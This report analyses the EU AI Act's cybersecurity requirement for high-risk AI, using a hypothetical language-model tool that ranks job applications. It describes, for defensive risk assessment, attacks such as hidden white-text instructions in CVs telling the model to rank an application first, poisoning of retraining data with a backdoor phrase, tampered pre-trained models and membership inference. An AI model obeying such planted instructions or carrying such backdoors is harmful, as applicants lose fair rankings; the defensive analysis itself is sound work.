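# Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: ranking risks and layering defences

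## What does the AI Act require of a high-risk system's security?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a small number of uses, sets strict product requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, adds transparency duties for some others and leaves the rest unregulated. Its cybersecurity requirement is that a high-risk AI system must withstand people who try to tamper with it. This requirement is set out in Article 15(5), while the rest of Article 15 deals mainly with accuracy and robustness. Its three sentences contain no number, test or list of approved techniques, so the amount of protection a company must build depends on how one reads the wording and on a technical standard that the European standards bodies have yet to finish.

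### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview page, gives as examples software that sorts CVs for recruiters, tools that score exams, and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. A system can also be high-risk because it belongs to a product, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery, that is regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the safety law must require third-party assessment for that kind of product.

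Both categories have exceptions. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the product category. An AI feature that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery will get its AI requirements through its own safety law. For the uses in Annex III, a provider may under certain conditions conclude that its system poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must document that assessment before marketing the system, and the authorities can ask to see it.

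The AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers, and makes providers responsible for cybersecurity. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, except for private purposes. Recital 76, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's binding articles, says providers should take "suitable measures, such as security controls".

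### An example: a tool that ranks job applications

This section tests the Act's wording on a hypothetical tool that a company sells to employers for sorting job applications. A language model, meaning a program trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language, compares each CV and cover letter with the job description and ranks the application. The tool ranks 50,000 applications a year, and recruiters work from the ranked list. The company adapted a pre-trained model from another developer. From time to time it retrains the model on recruiters' decisions about whom to invite, so that the rankings come closer to what recruiters want.

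The tool sorts CVs for recruitment, so it falls under Annex III. The company is the provider and the employers are deployers. The applicants are neither, although they would suffer most from a corrupted ranking and they write the text that the model reads. Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, which includes the data, interfaces, software and hardware as well as the trained model. A hardened model with a badly protected database would therefore not satisfy it.

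Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires a provider and its suppliers, including the developer of a pre-trained model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This is difficult for a company that simply downloads such a model, because it doesn't negotiate with the developer and so has no opportunity to ask how the developer protected its training data.

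### The three sentences of Article 15(5)

The first sentence requires a high-risk system to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting a vulnerability, or weakness, in the system. The paragraph before it covers accidents, and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. The sentence about attackers omits "as possible", so read literally it sets a stricter goal. No one could meet that goal, because no known technique stops every attack, but the second sentence makes the duty workable.

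It is not always clear who counts as an unauthorised third party. An applicant who rigs a CV seems to count, because permission to upload a CV is most naturally read as not including permission to rewrite the ranking. A dishonest recruiter at one of the employers is harder to classify, because the recruiter has a valid login and the company built the tool to learn from recruiters' decisions. Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties" where the article refers to "unauthorised" ones, but this doesn't resolve the question. A careful provider would plan for the dishonest recruiter anyway, because the damage to applicants is the same.

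The first sentence also does not obviously cover data theft, because someone who copies the CVs the company used to train the model has not altered the tool's use, outputs or performance. Recital 76 adds attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", and the third sentence of the paragraph names confidentiality attacks, so the duty does cover data theft.

The second sentence requires the technical solutions that secure the system to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The hardest question in the paragraph is what "appropriate" requires, but the AI Act does define risk, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A threat is a possible attack together with the kind of attacker who might carry it out. A threat carries little risk if the attack is unlikely or would do little harm. The risk that remains after the provider has taken measures is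 the residual risk.

A provider's ranking of risks depends on whose harm it counts. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, repeats the Act's definition of risk but adds a separate definition of "cybersecurity risk", adapted from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That second definition concerns loss or disruption from an incident, and a note to it mentions harm to an organisation. An attack on the ranking tool that quietly pushes older applicants down the list seriously harms them but doesn't hurt the provider until somebody notices. A company that ranked risks by its own losses would therefore put this attack near the bottom.

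The third sentence turns to vulnerabilities specific to AI. The solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five classes of problem. The Act defines none of the five verbs, so the following is their ordinary sense, applied to an attacker who corrupts the decisions on which the company retrains its model:

- To prevent the attack is to stop it from succeeding, for instance by capping how far any single account's decisions can influence the retraining.
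- To detect it is to notice it, perhaps by running the new and the old version on the same fixed set of applications and comparing the rankings.
- To respond is to act at once: the company suspends retraining and goes back to the previous version.
- To resolve is to remove the cause, which means finding the corrupted decisions, retraining without them and closing the route by which they came in.
- To control is to limit the consequences. If recruiters regularly look at a sample of low-ranked applications, a bad ranking does not by itself shut anyone out.

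The meaning of "control for", the last of these, is the least certain because the phrase is odd in a law on product safety. A heading in the contents list of the CEN-CENELEC draft, "Control - Impact limitation", suggests that it means limiting the impact of an attack. That reading also distinguishes "control" from "prevent".

The third sentence applies only "where appropriate", so a provider need not have a measure for every verb in every class, though it should be able to explain an omission. It also concerns only AI-specific vulnerabilities, while the first two sentences cover any way of tampering with the system. Recital 76 mentions attacks on "the underlying ICT infrastructure", meaning the ordinary computers, networks and software around the model. If someone guesses an administrator's password and edits the ranked lists directly, the provider has failed to keep the system resilient,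 even though the attack used no AI technique. The draft standard excludes such conventional security, so following it fully would cover only part of what Article 15(5) requires.

### The five classes of attack

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. An attacker can poison the ranking tool's data without breaking in. For example, a recruitment agency could put the same unusual phrase into a few hundred applications from excellent candidates, many of whom recruiters would invite. At the next retraining, the model would learn to treat the phrase as a mark of quality, and the agency could then add it to the applications of weak candidates. Looking for suspicious accounts is unlikely to reveal the attack, because every recruiter decision was honest.

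The retraining that makes this attack possible is also subject to Article 15(4) of the AI Act. For systems that keep learning after they reach the market, the article requires the provider to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. Recruiters mostly invite people whom the tool ranked highly, and those invitations become the next training data, so the tool can amplify its own mistakes even without an attacker. The company therefore has reason to monitor the retraining data for both tampering and biased feedback.

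Model poisoning happens earlier in the supply chain, when an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that a provider later builds into its system. For example, someone could publish an altered copy of a popular language model that behaves normally except that it rates a document highly whenever a certain word appears in it. If the company used that copy, its tool would be compromised from the start, even if the recruiter data were clean.

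In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input, called an adversarial example, that causes it to make a mistake. For example, an applicant might add an instruction to a CV, in white letters on a white background, to place this application first. Recruiters see a normal CV, but the model also processes the hidden line and may follow it. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for hiding instructions in material that a language model will later read. The Act does not use that term, but its phrase about inputs designed to make the model err fits this attack reasonably well. The draft standard has one heading for evasion and a separate one for threats to generative models, including large language models, so a provider of a tool like this one will have to consult both.

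Confidentiality attacks extract a system's training data, its model's parameters (the numbers the model has learned) or its hidden instructions. Recital 76 of the AI Act mentions membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. This could be serious for the ranking tool, because an employer with access to it might submit variants of a current employee's CV and infer from the scores that the employee had recently applied for jobs elsewhere.

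Model flaws differ from the other items in the list because a flaw is a weakness rather than an attack. The Act does not explain the term, but in a paragraph about hostile third parties, the sensible reading is a defect in the model that someone can exploit. The draft standard supports this reading with a heading on testing for "model or algorithm exploitation". Suppose the ranking model gives erratically high scores to applications that switch between two languages. Some bilingual applicants benefit by accident, and then a coaching firm notices the pattern and sells it as a service. The case now looks much like evasion, and the Act draws no line between the two. The practical difference is that the provider could have found this flaw with ordinary testing before any attacker appeared.

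The list is also not exhaustive, because the solutions must "include" measures against these five classes. The contents list of the CEN-CENELEC draft has a heading for each combination of the five classes and five verbs, 25 in all, plus the heading on generative models.

### Standards and the timetable

EU product laws usually set a goal and leave the technical details to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's standardisation request, authorities are to presume that a high-risk system which follows such a standard meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them. Without a harmonised standard, the provider has the same duty but must itself show that its solution meets the requirements.

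That is the current position for most of the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timetable that the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026. To speed up the work, they took a step they called exceptional and temporary. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that wins approval in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry wait until the next version.

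The high-risk requirements were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026) postponed them. The European Parliament and Council cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, including the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, whether or not the standards are ready. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15.

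If a provider lawfully sold the first unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, the requirements apply only once the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A company that launched its ranking tool in 2026 might hope to avoid Article 15(5) for years, but it keeps retraining the model, and the Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

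So far, one standard, EN 18286, has been cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider runs its organisation and gives no presumption that a product can resist attack.

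The cybersecurity draft is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC submitted it to enquiry on 7 May 2026, with a warning on the cover that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took comments until 15 July. In October the Parliament's research service still listed every standard except the one on quality management as under development. If the cybersecurity draft skips the formal vote, its first edition may look much like the May text, regardless of the comments. The process of developing these standards has also drawn criticism. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho published a request to the Commission concerning the organisations that write them, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

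A standards catalogue gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard. The quality management standard took about eleven weeks to go from announcement to citation. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would carry a presumption of conformity from around the end of March 2027, leaving the provider of the ranking tool about eight months to apply it.

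## What does "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" mean?

Until the Official Journal cites a cybersecurity standard, each provider must decide for itself how much protection is "appropriate". Most of the answer is in the surrounding articles, which require the provider to reduce the risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level, using techniques that experts generally acknowledge and that suit the system's intended purpose. The provider does not have to make the system impossible to attack. The Act is less clear about which facts count as "circumstances", whether a provider may use cost to justify weaker protection, whether the duty extends to staff and procedures, and how new a technique has to be.

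### What the surrounding articles add

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Recital 76 links the level of cybersecurity to the risks. A recital is not binding by itself, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that recitals have carried great weight in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. That legal analysis predates the 2026 amendments, but they kept the Act's core requirements, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

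Article 8(1) requires a provider to take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI when meeting any of the high-risk requirements. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The company in the running example sells its tool to rank applications for recruiters, who then decide. If it sold the same software to reject the bottom half automatically, a poisoned model would do more damage, because no recruiter would see the rejected applications. Measures that were appropriate for ranking could then be too weak.

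Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, a continuous process of finding, evaluating and reducing risks. The provider must first reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It must then add mitigation and control measures where appropriate for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The provider may stop reducing risks only when the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall.

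The overall test can change the result. Suppose the ranking tool has five weak points, and each gives attackers a 1% chance of corrupting the rankings in a given year. The company might accept any one of these risks. But if the five are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and the company must also judge whether that overall risk is acceptable. The Act doesn't specify an acceptable figure. The provider judges first, and a supervisory authority may later reject its judgement, but Article 9 gives the applicants, who would suffer the harm, no say.

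Security measures can also conflict with other requirements, and under Article 9(4) providers must find "an appropriate balance". If the company trained its model to ignore any text that looks like an instruction, the model might misread the CVs of people whose job is writing instructions. Researchers disagree about how general this problem is. Nolte and colleagues cite work in which hardening a model lowered its accuracy, and other work arguing that a model can be both hardened and accurate. The provider has to record such trade-offs in its technical documentation. Standards may include methods for measuring them, but Nolte and colleagues do not expect any standard to prescribe a fixed ratio, so the provider has to choose the balance.

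They conclude from these provisions that "appropriate" is partly a concession to technical limits. Nobody can anticipate every attack, and a defence against a known attack can fail because attackers adapt to it. They also take "risks" to mean only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On that reading, the theft of the ranking model would matter because the thief could test CVs against the copy, unobserved, until one came out on top. The company's loss of a trade secret would not be enough by itself.

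The difference between "appropriate" and "adequate", the word Article 55 uses for the level of cybersecurity required of the most capable general-purpose models, matters little. In ordinary English, "adequate" means good enough and "appropriate" means right for the situation, which could put high-risk systems above a bare minimum. But Nolte and colleagues found that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both, and Recital 115 uses both English words in the same sentence.

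### "Resilient" and "as resilient as possible"

Only the rule on accidents, Article 15(4), contains the words "as possible", so on a literal reading the Act is stricter about attacks than about accidents. Nolte and colleagues conclude the opposite. They read "as resilient as possible" as demanding the highest level a provider can reach, and plain "resilient" as a slightly lower standard. They explain that a provider largely controls the errors and faults in its own system but has much less control over what outsiders do.

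The argument about the wording has some merit, because the next sentence of Article 15(5) requires only appropriate solutions, which may be less than everything possible. The argument about control is weaker. The company can't control attackers, but Article 15(5) concerns attackers who exploit vulnerabilities in the system, and the company can control those vulnerabilities about as well as it controls ordinary bugs. It also has little control over many accidents. For example, a CV template that confuses the model may suddenly become fashionable.

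The same weakness can also fall under both paragraphs, as in the earlier example of the model that gives erratically high scores to applications that switch between two languages. When bilingual applicants trigger the flaw by accident, Article 15(4) applies and the company must make the tool as resilient as possible. When a coaching firm sells the trick, Article 15(5) applies. Even if the standard for attacks were lower, the company would still have to fix this flaw to the higher standard. Article 9 further reduces the difference between the two standards, because it requires risks to be reduced as far as technically feasible and makes no exception for risks that come from attackers.

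Some weaknesses would never be triggered by accident, such as a model's tendency to obey a hidden instruction. Even for these, it is hard to name a measure that a provider could safely leave out because the standard is slightly lower. But the same effort achieves less against attacks, because an applicant who wants to cheat may change their CV to get around a new filter, while accidental formatting errors don't change in response to it. It seems fairer to say that the Act expects similar diligence against accidents and attacks, and that an authority should expect less complete success against attacks.

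### The Joint Research Centre's four principles

The Commission's own scientists had tackled the requirement before the Act was final. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by its Joint Research Centre, analysed the proposed law. The proposal already contained the phrase about circumstances and risks, so the analysis is still useful, though it binds nobody. It gives four guiding principles:

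1. The duty to be secure falls on the whole AI system, and only indirectly on the parts inside it.
2. To comply, a provider needs a security risk assessment that takes account of how the system is designed.
3. Securing the system takes an integrated and continuous approach that combines proven cybersecurity practice with measures specific to AI.
4. The known techniques for securing AI models have limits.

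The law's requirements apply to the whole system, so a provider can sometimes make up for a weak model with safeguards elsewhere. The company may be unable to train a language model to ignore every hidden instruction, but it can remove invisible text before the model reads the CV, and recruiters can check a sample of the rankings.

Nolte and colleagues emphasise the components more. Article 15(5) names training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model, and they infer that a provider must assess each component individually and then combine the results. This is compatible with the first principle as long as one weak component does not automatically make the whole system fail the assessment. But a provider that only adds up separate results could still miss an attack. For example, the program that extracts text from CVs may pass its test because it extracts all the text, and the model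 may pass because it follows instructions correctly. Together they let a sentence that an applicant has hidden in white text on a white background reach the model and change the ranking.

Nolte and colleagues also propose a test for deciding which vulnerabilities are specific to AI, a question the Act leaves open. A vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. A hidden instruction to rank an application first would have no effect on a program that counts keywords, so that vulnerability counts as AI-specific. Hidden keywords would fool both kinds of program, so that vulnerability does not, even though the applicant hides the text in the same way. The company has to deal with both, because only the third sentence of Article 15(5) is limited to AI-specific vulnerabilities.

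The second principle leads to two levels of risk assessment. At the level of the Act, the provider assesses what harm the system could do to people's health, safety or rights. At the security level, it assesses how someone could attack this particular system and how likely that is. A system is legally high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to, regardless of how exposed it is to attackers, so a high-risk system can have a low security risk.

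For example, an employer might run the ranking tool on a single computer without an internet connection. The tool would still be high-risk, because it would still influence who gets a job, but an attacker could no longer reach it over a network to submit thousands of trial CVs and watch how the scores change. The employer still could not assume that the risk was low, because a CV on a memory stick can carry a hidden instruction, and someone may have tampered with the model before the employer installed it.

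The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a provider needs both assessments. The first mainly shows how severe a harm would be, and the second how likely an attack is to cause it. A provider that looks only at severity will spend as much on protecting an isolated system as an exposed one, while looking only at technical exposure may lead it to neglect an unlikely attack that would deprive many people of a job.

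Under the fourth principle, the European Commission's researchers warned that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. So a provider's best effort may still not be "appropriate". If testing showed that any applicant could reach the top of the list with a hidden sentence, and neither filters nor recruiters' checks reduced that risk to an acceptable level, the company would have to redesign the tool or keep it off the market. It might, for example, use the model only to extract qualifications, then rank applicants on them with a fixed formula. Defences have changed since 2023, and a provider should look at current ones before concluding that its system cannot comply.

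### Which circumstances are relevant

The Act does not define "relevant circumstances". Nolte and colleagues take the phrase to mean any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity. They base this on Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to mention "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the system's expected level of security. In an appendix, they acknowledge that "relevant" could also mean only circumstances important for a particular purpose, and they ask standards bodies to settle the matter. The comparison with Article 13 is reasonable but not conclusive, since lawmakers who wanted the same meaning in both articles could have used the same words.

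The CEN-CENELEC draft standard on AI cybersecurity defines the word much more narrowly. There, circumstances are "situational, short-term" conditions, inside or outside the system, that create or shape a risk in a particular situation. The draft uses a different word, "environment", for the structural and long-term factors that influence security, whether physical, digital or organisational. The two readings sort the facts about the ranking tool differently:

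| Fact about the ranking tool | Nolte and colleagues | CEN-CENELEC draft definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can submit a CV | Circumstance | Environment |
| The company built the tool on a downloaded model | Circumstance | Environment |
| During a hiring rush, recruiters skip their checks | Circumstance, if foreseeable | Circumstance |
| A new way of hiding text in CVs spreads online | Circumstance, once known or foreseeable | Circumstance |

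If the narrow definition governed Article 15(5), the facts that matter most to the tool's security would not count as circumstances. The company would still have to deal with them because they affect the risks, which the article mentions separately. The definition would mainly affect what the company does about a fact and where it records it. A short-term condition calls for a measure the company can switch on and off, such as postponing retraining until the hiring rush is over. The fact that anyone can submit a CV calls for a permanent design choice. If the company considered only permanent facts, it might build good filters but have no plan for the week in which recruiters stop checking. Following the draft's definition literally could lead it to list the hiring rush in its file but leave out the fact that strangers write the tool's input.

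The draft uses the term more broadly than it defines it. Its introduction includes the scale of the system, the properties of its data and its "real-world environment" among the relevant circumstances. Its clause on determining circumstances has separate headings for the operational context and the assets that need protection, both of which are usually long-lasting. This broader usage fits Article 15(5) better, and the final standard may well adjust the definition. Even if it doesn't, a standard can't narrow the Act. A company that records both kinds of fact will be safe under either reading, though its file will be longer.

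The comparison with Article 13 makes it hard for a small company to argue that its tight budget is also a relevant circumstance. The circumstances in that article are facts that help a deployer judge how secure the system will be in use, and it would be strange for a provider to write in its instructions that the system is less secure because money was short.

### Whether cost may count

Article 15(5) of the AI Act doesn't mention cost, but other EU laws do. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, includes implementation costs among the factors an organisation takes into account when it chooses security measures. Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors such as energy and health, does the same.

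The simplest explanation is that cost does not count. Lawmakers could have reused the wording from the GDPR and NIS2 but didn't. Article 9 refers to what is technically feasible, which is an engineering question rather than a financial one. Article 17, on quality management, lets a provider scale its internal organisation to its size but still requires the level of protection needed for compliance. There is also more reason to be strict here than in a law that mostly protects an organisation's own services, because the applicants bear much of the resulting risk if the company saves money on security.

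On the other hand, "appropriate" is a relative word, and it would be odd if a provider had to pay for every feasible measure, however small its benefit. Recital 64 says that measures should be "proportionate and effective", and Article 9(3) confines risk management to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. The CEN-CENELEC draft also lets a provider substitute another measure when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies the choice in its documentation. The draft is weaker support than it seems, however, because "attainable" may have nothing to do with price. The preceding sentence is about techniques that are not yet mature or available for every kind of system.

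A proposal in legal scholarship would take cost into account by applying a principle from safety engineering called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The principle sorts risks into three bands. Some are intolerable whatever the benefits, some are so small that they need little attention, and those in between are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. The proposal places the AI Act's banned uses in the top band and high-risk systems in the middle one. A provider of a high-risk system would then have to keep adding measures until the next one cost grossly more than it was worth. If a measure costs *C* and reduces the expected harm by *ΔH*, the provider could leave it out only if *C* > *k* × *ΔH*, where *k* is well above 1. A measure that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents would therefore still be compulsory.

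This would give providers a method, which the word "appropriate" alone does not. But the formula needs *ΔH* in the same units as *C*, and nobody can reliably price an unfair rejection or a leaked job application. The proposal acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for such harms, and says that systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable in any case. A company could therefore use the formula to compare two filters, but not to argue that discrimination against older applicants was too expensive to prevent.

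The proposal also suggests that a provider could defend a risk as acceptable if nobody yet knows how to reduce it. That conflicts with the Joint Research Centre's warning that some systems may be unable to comply. The warning fits the Act better, because Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable as well as reduced. Even under ALARP, a risk in the top band remains intolerable if no one can reduce it.

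The most defensible position is that the company may use cost to choose between measures that are each good enough. Suppose it considers two ways of catching hidden text in CVs. An employee could compare every CV with the text the model received, which would take 2,500 hours a year for 50,000 applications at three minutes each. Or a program could convert each page into an image and pass on only the words a person would see. If tests show that both leave an acceptable risk, the company may choose the program because it is cheaper. If the program leaves an unacceptable risk, its low price doesn't justify using it, and the company has to pay for the manual checks or find something else that works.

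### Whether organisational measures are required

An organisational measure is a rule about people and procedures, such as requiring two employees to approve every retraining of the ranking model. Article 15(4) calls for "technical and organisational measures" against accidents, and the GDPR and NIS2 provisions on security also mention both. Article 15(5) mentions only "technical solutions", which suggests providers don't have to take organisational measures against attackers. Nolte and colleagues report that scholars criticised this omission while the Act was being negotiated, and they consider it unclear whether the Act implies such a duty.

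The argument for an implicit duty starts from the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which defines cybersecurity as the "activities necessary to protect" systems, their users and others. Those activities naturally include what staff do. Some technical solutions are also useless without people. An alarm about corrupted training data achieves nothing unless somebody has the job of reading it and the authority to suspend retraining. Elsewhere, the AI Act requires a quality management system, and *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation by Kilian Gross, deputy director of the European AI Office (the Commission's AI department), lists quality management among the ways of handling cybersecurity risks.

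Nolte and colleagues think that Article 26(1) eases the problem, because it requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. This helps when a recruiter shares a password, but not when the provider's own staff alter the training data or replace the model before any employer is involved.

The CEN-CENELEC draft does not settle the dispute. Its scope and its definition of a control both include organisational as well as technical solutions, but the annex that recommends organisational controls is informative, so a provider can follow the standard without adopting them. Probably the best reading of Article 15(5) is that a technical solution which depends on staff is appropriate only if the provider makes sure the staff are there, and that organisational measures are not otherwise required. For the ranking tool, this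 covers the person who reads the alarm and the people who approve a retraining. It would not obviously cover general security training for the sales department.

### Accepted practice or the latest research

Article 8(1) refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In product law, "state of the art" usually means what competent practitioners know and can reasonably use, whereas machine learning researchers use it to mean the best reported result. The words "generally acknowledged" favour the product-law meaning, since a result from one new paper is not yet generally acknowledged. Gross likewise refers to "state-of-the-art cybersecurity practice".

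This reading also makes technical sense. Attackers adapt to defences, so a defence that looks excellent in its first paper may fail once others try to break it. An older method that has survived such attempts can be the better choice. A duty to adopt the newest technique could lead the company to replace a filter it understands with one that nobody has seriously attacked.

But if the phrase meant only what most companies already do, a careless industry could set its own standard. A method may be generally acknowledged among experts even though few companies have installed it. Attackers can also use a new paper on the day it appears. Nolte and colleagues stress that risk management is continuous, so a provider has to keep reconsidering the right level of cybersecurity as techniques improve. They also warn that standards can fall behind.

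Treating attacks and defences separately resolves much of the disagreement. Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and a published attack is known. Suppose a paper shows that a specially made font can display one sentence to a recruiter while the file contains a different sentence for the model. The company should take the attack seriously at once, even if no applicant has tried it yet. It can use the established defence of converting the page to an image, provided its own tests show that this works, and doesn't have to install the experimental filter from the same paper.

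### Guidelines from the Commission

The Act tasks the European Commission with issuing guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed them among the documents to develop during 2026. In May, the Commission released a different item on the list, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which helps a company decide whether its system is high-risk and leaves the requirements to later guidelines. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had issued the guidelines on the requirements.

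Guidelines on cybersecurity could usefully say whether cost counts and whether Article 15(5) covers organisational measures, because a provider can't answer either question with confidence from the text. But they would not settle either question. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the introductory part of the May draft, states that the classification guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The same would hold for guidelines on cybersecurity. If the company behind the ranking tool leaves out a measure because it is expensive, it risks a court later deciding that cost doesn't count.

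## How are the risks of a particular system found and ranked?

A company has to know which attacks its system faces and which matter most before it can choose between defences or decide that it has done enough. The AI Act requires providers to identify and evaluate risks but doesn't prescribe a method. The draft cybersecurity standard sets out a sequence of steps, and government agencies have published lists of attacks that help companies identify the risks. Ranking the attacks is harder than finding them. Many companies use a grid of likelihood and severity, which can put risks in almost the reverse of the right order. Calculating the expected harm avoids that error, but it requires a probability for each attack, and past incidents are a poor guide to what an attacker will do next.

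### From circumstances to acceptable risks

The CEN-CENELEC draft on AI cybersecurity has five steps before the provider selects any measures. For the tool that ranks job applications, they might go like this:

1. Determine the relevant circumstances and the assets that need protection. Anyone can submit a CV, and recruiters may skip their checks during a hiring rush. The assets include the model, the old applications it learned from and the record of recruiters' decisions.
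2. Identify the vulnerabilities specific to AI. For instance, the model cannot reliably distinguish an applicant's description of a job from an instruction.
3. Identify the threats. An applicant could exploit that weakness by hiding a sentence in white text.
4. Determine which risks are relevant, which means asking how likely each attack is and whom it would harm.
5. Decide which risks are acceptable, and connect the others to measures that control them.

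In practice a provider will go back and forth between these steps, and the draft has headings on the links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures. Suppose the company hears that a recruitment agency has started to sell CV coaching. This news about a threat should prompt the company to ask what an agency with hundreds of applications could do. It may then find a vulnerability it had missed, such as having no limit on how much one agency's candidates can influence the retraining.

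The list of assets needs particular care, because a company won't look for attacks on an asset it has left out. The draft has a normative annex on AI-specific assets, which anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a paper by the French cybersecurity agency that agencies from 18 other countries co-signed, recommends mapping the supply chain as well. It divides that chain into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. It also advises providers to track every connection between the AI system and other systems, and to check that the system's use requires each one. If the ranking tool needs only the job description but can read the employer's whole personnel database, the company can cut that access and remove a route of attack before it ranks any risks.

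The results of applying the cybersecurity draft go into the general risk management process that Article 9 requires, not a separate one. The companion draft for that process, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and states that it is not for managing risks that organisations face. The company's security staff therefore have to work out what each attack would do to applicants, not just list threats to the business.

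An annex to the companion draft relates four concepts: hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm. For instructions hidden in a CV, the hazard could be that the model obeys text in CVs, and the risk scenario that an applicant exploits this. The hazardous situation would be that a recruiter sees a false ranking, and the harm that a better candidate gets no interview. The AI Act defines risk by the harm, and whether harm follows depends on what the recruiter does with the ranking. A security team might overlook this step and end its analysis at the false ranking, because the attack has already succeeded by then.

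The companion draft also notes that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. This is a further reason to plan for the dishonest recruiter.

### Describing the attacker

A list of threats is more useful if it describes attackers consistently. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, offers a vocabulary for this, though it has no legal force in the EU. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack takes place during training or use.

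An attacker's goal may be to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation), or obtain private information. For generative models, NIST adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs. An attacker's capabilities may include control over the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs. An attacker with "query access" can submit inputs and see the results. One with "resource control" can change documents or web pages that the model will read later, which indirect prompt injection requires.

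Four invented threats to the ranking tool, labelled A to D, will serve for the rest of the section:

| Threat | Likely attacker | Goal | Access and capability | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden instructions in CVs | An applicant | Wrong ranking | The upload form; controls a document the model reads | Almost none |
| B: poisoned feedback | A recruitment agency | Wrong ranking | Many applications; controls part of the training data | That the tool learns from invitations |
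| C: tampered component | Someone who publishes an altered copy of a language model | Wrong ranking | A public download site; controls the model | Full knowledge of the component, little of the tool |
| D: data leak | Someone with a recruiter's login | Private information | Can query the tool repeatedly | Little at first |

Describing the attacker this precisely can reveal where an attack is weak. In B, the agency writes the applications but recruiters decide whom to invite, so the agency controls the data but not the labels, which NIST calls a clean-label attack. To benefit, the agency must also put its phrase into later applications. This makes it a backdoor attack, in which a hidden trigger activates the learned behaviour. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. The company can therefore look for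 the phrase in both the training data and later applications.

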